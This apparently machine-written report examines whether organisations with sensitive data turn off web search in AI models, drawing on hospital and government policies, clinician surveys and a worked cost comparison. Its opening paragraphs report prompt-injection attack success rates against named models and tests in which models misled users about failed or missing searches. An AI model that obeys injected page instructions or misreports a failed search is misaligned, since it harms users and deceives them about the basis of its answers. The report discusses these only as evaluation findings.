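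Retrieved pages can also carry hidden hostile instructions, known as prompt injections. A model that reads no outside pages avoids this risk. OpenAI's own automated attacks failed against GPT-6 Astra 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from public contests and estimated that an attacker who tried 15 times in a given scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks targeted coding, tools and computer use, not ordinary web search, so the rate for a hospital's drug queries could be quite different. The 8.5% rate is an improvement, but it is too high for an assistant that can both read patient records and send messages.

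Turning search off also creates a smaller risk, because the model's answer may not disclose that it couldn't look something up. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking questions that required browsing and made the browser return errors, the model's answers misled the user about the failure 9.1% of the time. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. An organisation that blocks searches should have its software tell the user, instead of relying on the model to do it.

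### Which tasks need retrieval most

Retrieval matters most when the answer is new, private or obscure, or when someone has to check it against a source. The bank needs it for almost all its research on Fabrikam, because the share price, the latest accounts and the rumours of rival bids are all more recent than any model's training. A lawyer needs it for any area of law that changed recently and for court filings, where each cited source must exist and say what the filing claims it says. A doctor needs it for questions about a rare disease or a new drug. HalluHard's medical results suggest that any answer that has to follow a particular guideline needs it too.

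The case for searching is weaker when the question is about settled knowledge. A strong current model can probably explain the hearsay rule, or how ritonavir blocks the enzyme that breaks down triamcinolone, without looking anything up. But the doctor also asked which drug should replace ritonavir, which depends on current guidelines, and an outdated answer could leave the patient's HIV poorly controlled. The doctor might reasonably accept the explanation from the model's memory but insist on a search for the treatment.

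An organisation can turn search off and lose almost no accuracy on tasks where the user supplies the text, such as summarising a discharge letter, translating a consent form, listing the deadlines in a contract or rewriting an email. Models still make mistakes on these tasks. On Google's test of whether long answers stick to a supplied document, the best of 15 models scored 74.2%, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. But a web search wouldn't correct a misread contract, and it could send part of the contract to a search provider.

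On tasks where retrieval matters, going without it usually reduces accuracy by far more than the few percent of search quality lost with several of the encrypted systems. A hospital that can't yet afford private search could turn search off for discharge summaries and leave it on for treatment questions that contain no identifying details.

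## Whether privacy concerns push sensitive users to ungrounded models

Because a search can disclose the question, the organisations with the most sensitive questions may be the most likely to turn search off. If so, hospitals, law firms and defence departments get less accurate answers than people who use the same models with search on for less sensitive tasks.

For privacy concerns to push sensitive users to rely on ungrounded models, organisations must turn search off because of privacy, not cost or delay. Their staff must then ask the model questions it needs search to answer, and act on the answers without checking them elsewhere. There is good evidence that some organisations turn search off for privacy, but much less about what their staff do next.

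### Organisations that turn web search off

Northeast Ohio Medical University turned off Copilot's web search for everyone because Bing's separate terms put sensitive data at risk, according to NEOMED's *Microsoft Copilot*. The university warns staff that questions that depend on current information, such as a request to summarise last month's dementia research, may now get outdated or inaccurate answers. But the warning also discourages staff from asking such questions, so the case doesn't show that they rely on wrong answers.

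Microsoft turns web search off by default in GCC, its cloud for US government customers, and in the more restricted GCC High. Microsoft (2024) gave "US Government requirements" as the reason for the GCC default, and Microsoft (2025) wrote that sensitive government information should not leave GCC High. For commercial customers, Microsoft turned web search on by default, and *Copilot responses improved with web content* (2024) announced that the company would switch individual users' web setting from off to on.

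Government administrators can turn search on, so the default doesn't show what they choose. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention to safeguard sensitive information from external web search* (2026) records the August launch of the control that blocks a search only when the prompt contains sensitive data. It launched in these clouds and the Defense Department's, and it would be pointless there if every agency kept search off, so some agencies presumably turn search on.

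The Dutch education and research cooperative SURF commissioned a privacy assessment of Copilot. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists blocking access to Bing among the recommended settings. Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (May 2026), written for Microsoft, reports that a reassessment left the overall recommendation unchanged.

Some products don't offer web search. BastionGPT, a chatbot for healthcare workers, leaves it out because the company hasn't yet found a way to provide it that meets its standard for patient data. The company suggests that customers supply their own reference documents, which also lets them choose which version of a guideline the model uses.

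Turning off web search doesn't always leave a model ungrounded. The Dutch assessment covered licences that let Copilot search a university's own files, and a BastionGPT customer can upload a guideline. The model can't search the news or the wider medical literature in these cases, but it can still use documents the users already have.

Administrators can also choose a middle setting, which turns web search off when Copilot works with internal files and leaves it on otherwise. But in a comment on a Microsoft event page by Gilbert (2025), a customer who had chosen this setting reported that a new browser version of Copilot left search on anyway.

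### Organisations that restrict the question instead

England's National Health Service kept web search on in Copilot despite identifying the privacy problem. Its *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (Davenport, 2025) notes that a query could contain personal data and that NHS England can't control where Bing processes it. The assessment rates harm from processing outside the UK and EU as "more likely than not" and the overall risk as medium. As a remedy, it proposes reconsidering whether to keep web search on, but NHS England had not decided when it issued the document.

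The same assessment bars staff from using Copilot for diagnosis or treatment decisions. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* encourages staff to use the tool to find information online, but forbids them to enter confidential data or ask it to interpret clinical information. Columbia University's medical centre likewise limits several general AI tools to non-sensitive data.

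Under the Liverpool rules, the doctor with the HIV patient couldn't ask Copilot her question, with or without search. She would have to ask a pharmacist or look up the interaction herself. That would take longer, but it wouldn't necessarily make her answer less accurate.

Other hospitals approve a specialist tool for such questions. UCI Health in California allows DynaMedex, a licensed clinical reference, and its AI assistant, Dyna AI, inside its patient record system, and restricts the use of other language models for clinical queries. Doctors there can still get answers based on medical sources.

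### Sensitive users who keep searching

Doctors' use of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions from published research, is the best evidence against the hypothesis that privacy concerns push sensitive users to ungrounded models. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of 950,000 US doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who sent the service 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, or about 284 each. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

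Just over half of the questions concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about the study, reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and that the study didn't measure whether the answers were right. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the finding that a very large number of clinicians use a hosted, grounded tool.

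The service is also becoming easier for hospitals to adopt. In December 2026, the company began offering free integration with hospitals' patient record systems, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the offer supports the HIPAA agreements hospitals need.

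Doctors still worry about privacy. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US doctors for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), and patient privacy was the only one of ten areas where more of them expected AI to do harm than good. Yet 39% of those asked about their own practice used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024.

In the survey, 71% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when a tool didn't come from their own institution, compared with 42% when it did. This fits doctors preferring approved tools better than it fits them avoiding search. But the survey questions were about AI in general, so the results can't show whether any doctor had turned search off.

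Lawyers have typed their clients' problems into commercial databases such as Westlaw and Lexis for decades, and the owners of both now sell AI assistants that draw on them. A law firm that blocks web search in a general chatbot may therefore still have a grounded tool for legal research. Law firms and banks publish their AI rules less readily than hospitals and universities do, so it is harder to tell how many firms work this way.

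The US military has also chosen grounding for some sensitive work. The War Department connected the version of Gemini on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, to Google Search to reduce hallucinations. It cleared the platform for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. That approval doesn't extend to classified work, where the questions are more sensitive. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the platform in 2026.

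New products can give users with sensitive data an alternative to turning web search off. In its Copilot guidance, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) tells staff to turn web search off whenever a prompt contains patient data. In April 2026, UTMB Health (2026) announced a separate AI web search, built with Anthropic and the company Qualified Health, that it describes as HIPAA-compliant. The University of Texas System intends to extend it to more than 130,000 clinicians and staff. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare that supports HIPAA compliance and gives cited answers from medical sources.

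### When staff turn to consumer tools

If the hospital's approved assistant can't search, the doctor may use her phone to ask a consumer chatbot that can. She would probably get a more accurate answer, but by turning search off, the hospital would have made the leak worse. The approved assistant might have sent Bing a few words about two drugs, while the chatbot's company would get her whole description of the patient, linked to her personal account.

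This can happen without anyone intending to break the rules. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, warns healthcare providers that a clinician may use a protected chatbot at work and later open its consumer version at home. The two look much alike, but the hospital's agreement covers only the work version.

Hospital managers are concerned about unapproved tools. In July 2026, the chief executive and chief information officer of USA Health in Alabama sent staff a message about such tools that named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Fox and Whetstine, 2026). When UTMB Health announced its new search, it acknowledged that staff had previously had to leave its protected systems and use consumer browsers and tools to find much of the current information they needed.

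The size of the problem is much less clear. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT for medical office staff* quotes a 2026 analysis in which 66% of doctors actively use AI tools but only about 23% of health systems have HIPAA agreements for them. The 43-point gap doesn't measure how many doctors use AI without protection, because the first figure is a share of doctors and the second is a share of health systems. The 66% also matches the American Medical Association's figure for 2024, which combined the 48% of doctors who used AI with the 18% who weren't sure what their practice offered.

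Some organisations respond to privacy concerns by avoiding AI altogether for sensitive work, rather than moving to an ungrounded model. In a comment on Parekh's (2025) Microsoft blog post, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search*, one customer wrote that their company tells staff never to use Copilot, or any other AI, for anything confidential.

### How to measure the effect

None of these policies, surveys and usage figures shows how many people rely on ungrounded answers because of privacy concerns. OpenEvidence's user numbers, for instance, don't include doctors who stayed away for that reason. A survey of administrators could show how many turn search off and why, but not what users then do with their questions.

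A better study would follow an organisation that changes the setting in some departments before others, in a random order:

1. Administrators record their reasons for the setting before the study begins.
2. Software counts the prompts for which the assistant would have searched, in departments with search on and off.
3. A sample of staff report what they did after each such prompt: relied on the answer, checked it elsewhere, used a personal account or gave up.
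4. Experts who don't know which setting applied mark the answers that staff finally used.

The last step matters most. If a doctor gets an outdated answer from the assistant and then finds the right one in a clinical reference, turning search off has delayed her but hasn't left her with the wrong answer. An evaluation that grades only the assistant's answers would count this as an error.

The University of Texas System could run such a study while it extends its new search to other institutions. Copilot customers could do part of it with existing tools, because the control that blocks sensitive searches also records its activity for administrators (Microsoft, 2026).

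### Is it a false choice?

One argument that the tradeoff is real comes from Microsoft's contracts. They exclude Copilot's web queries from the company's HIPAA commitments, so a hospital can't make those queries compliant by relying on doctors to be careful. A commenter on Parekh's post, who works for a large healthcare organisation, argued that the essence of a prompt still leaves Microsoft's protected service even after Microsoft removes the user's identity. The commenter wished for a copy of the web inside that service, refreshed every day.

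The incentives also favour turning search off. If a query exposes a patient, the hospital may have to report it, and the person who left search on is likely to be blamed. If a doctor receives outdated advice because search was off, probably nobody will connect the two. A hospital could therefore turn search off even when that does more harm than good.

The opposing argument is that few sensitive users have to choose between a web search that leaks their queries and no search. Doctors can use a clinical reference under a HIPAA agreement, and lawyers can use a legal database their firm already pays for. An administrator can block only the risky searches, or the organisation can index its own documents. On this view, if hospital staff rely on an ungrounded chatbot for treatment questions, the cause is the hospital's choice of product rather than privacy.

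For most medical questions, this second argument seems stronger. But many doctors have resolved the tradeoff by trusting another company with their questions, which doesn't keep those questions private. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues point out that anyone with a clinician's queries and appointment schedule could link patients to the subjects their doctor looked up. They also cite a 2026 breach at Cegedim Santé, a medical software company, that exposed 15 million medical files.

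The tradeoff is harder to avoid when the subject of the search is itself confidential. Parekh recommends that Microsoft's customers keep web search on by default, but lists merger research among the uses that need care, and advises them to make sure that prompts don't disclose non-public details. That is difficult for the bank, because it can't research Fabrikam on the web without naming it.

### A drug question and a secret merger

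A simple calculation shows why the two cases differ. Search is worth using if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

- Expected benefit = (error rate without search − error rate with search) × average cost of an error
- Expected harm = chance of a harmful disclosure × cost of that disclosure

Suppose the doctor asks a routine drug question with no identifying details, and the bank asks about Fabrikam's latest accounts. The inputs below are invented. The average harm from an error is fairly low because the doctor and the bank's analysts would catch most mistakes before they did damage.

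| | Routine drug question | Secret merger |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without search | 10% | 50% |
| Error rate with search | 4% | 10% |
| Average cost of an error | $500 | $2,000 |
| **Expected benefit of search** | **$30** | **$800** |
| Chance of a harmful disclosure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of that disclosure | $200,000 | $50 million |
| **Expected harm from search** | **$0.20** | **$5,000** |

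Of the two, only the doctor should search, even though search prevents far more errors for the bank. For the bank, a leak could raise the price of the whole takeover, while most errors about the accounts would only create some extra work.

The doctor's decision also depends much less on the exact inputs. The chance of a harmful disclosure would have to be 150 times higher, about 1 in 6,700, before she should stop searching. The bank should search if it thinks the chance is below 1 in 62,500. Nobody can measure such a small probability reliably, especially when misuse of queries is rarely discovered, so two sensible banks could make opposite decisions.

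Suppose a private search method prevents 95% as many errors as ordinary search and adds $10 per question in computing and waiting time. One version hides the topic and removes 99% of the disclosure risk. Another, like the systems that search an encrypted shortlist, reveals the approximate topic and removes only half the risk. The table shows the benefit minus all these costs, compared with not searching.

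| Option | Routine drug question | Secret merger |
|---|---|---|
| No search | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary search | +$29.80 | −$4,200 |
| Private search that hides the topic | +$18.50 | +$700 |
| Private search that reveals the approximate topic | +$18.40 | −$1,750 |

Private search makes the doctor slightly worse off because she pays $10 to avoid an expected loss of 20 cents. Hiding the topic turns the bank's large expected loss into a gain, but the weaker protection isn't enough to do that.

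No major search engine sells the stronger version for the open web. For anything but breaking news, though, the bank could get much of the benefit by downloading the latest accounts of every company in Fabrikam's industry and searching them on its own machines.
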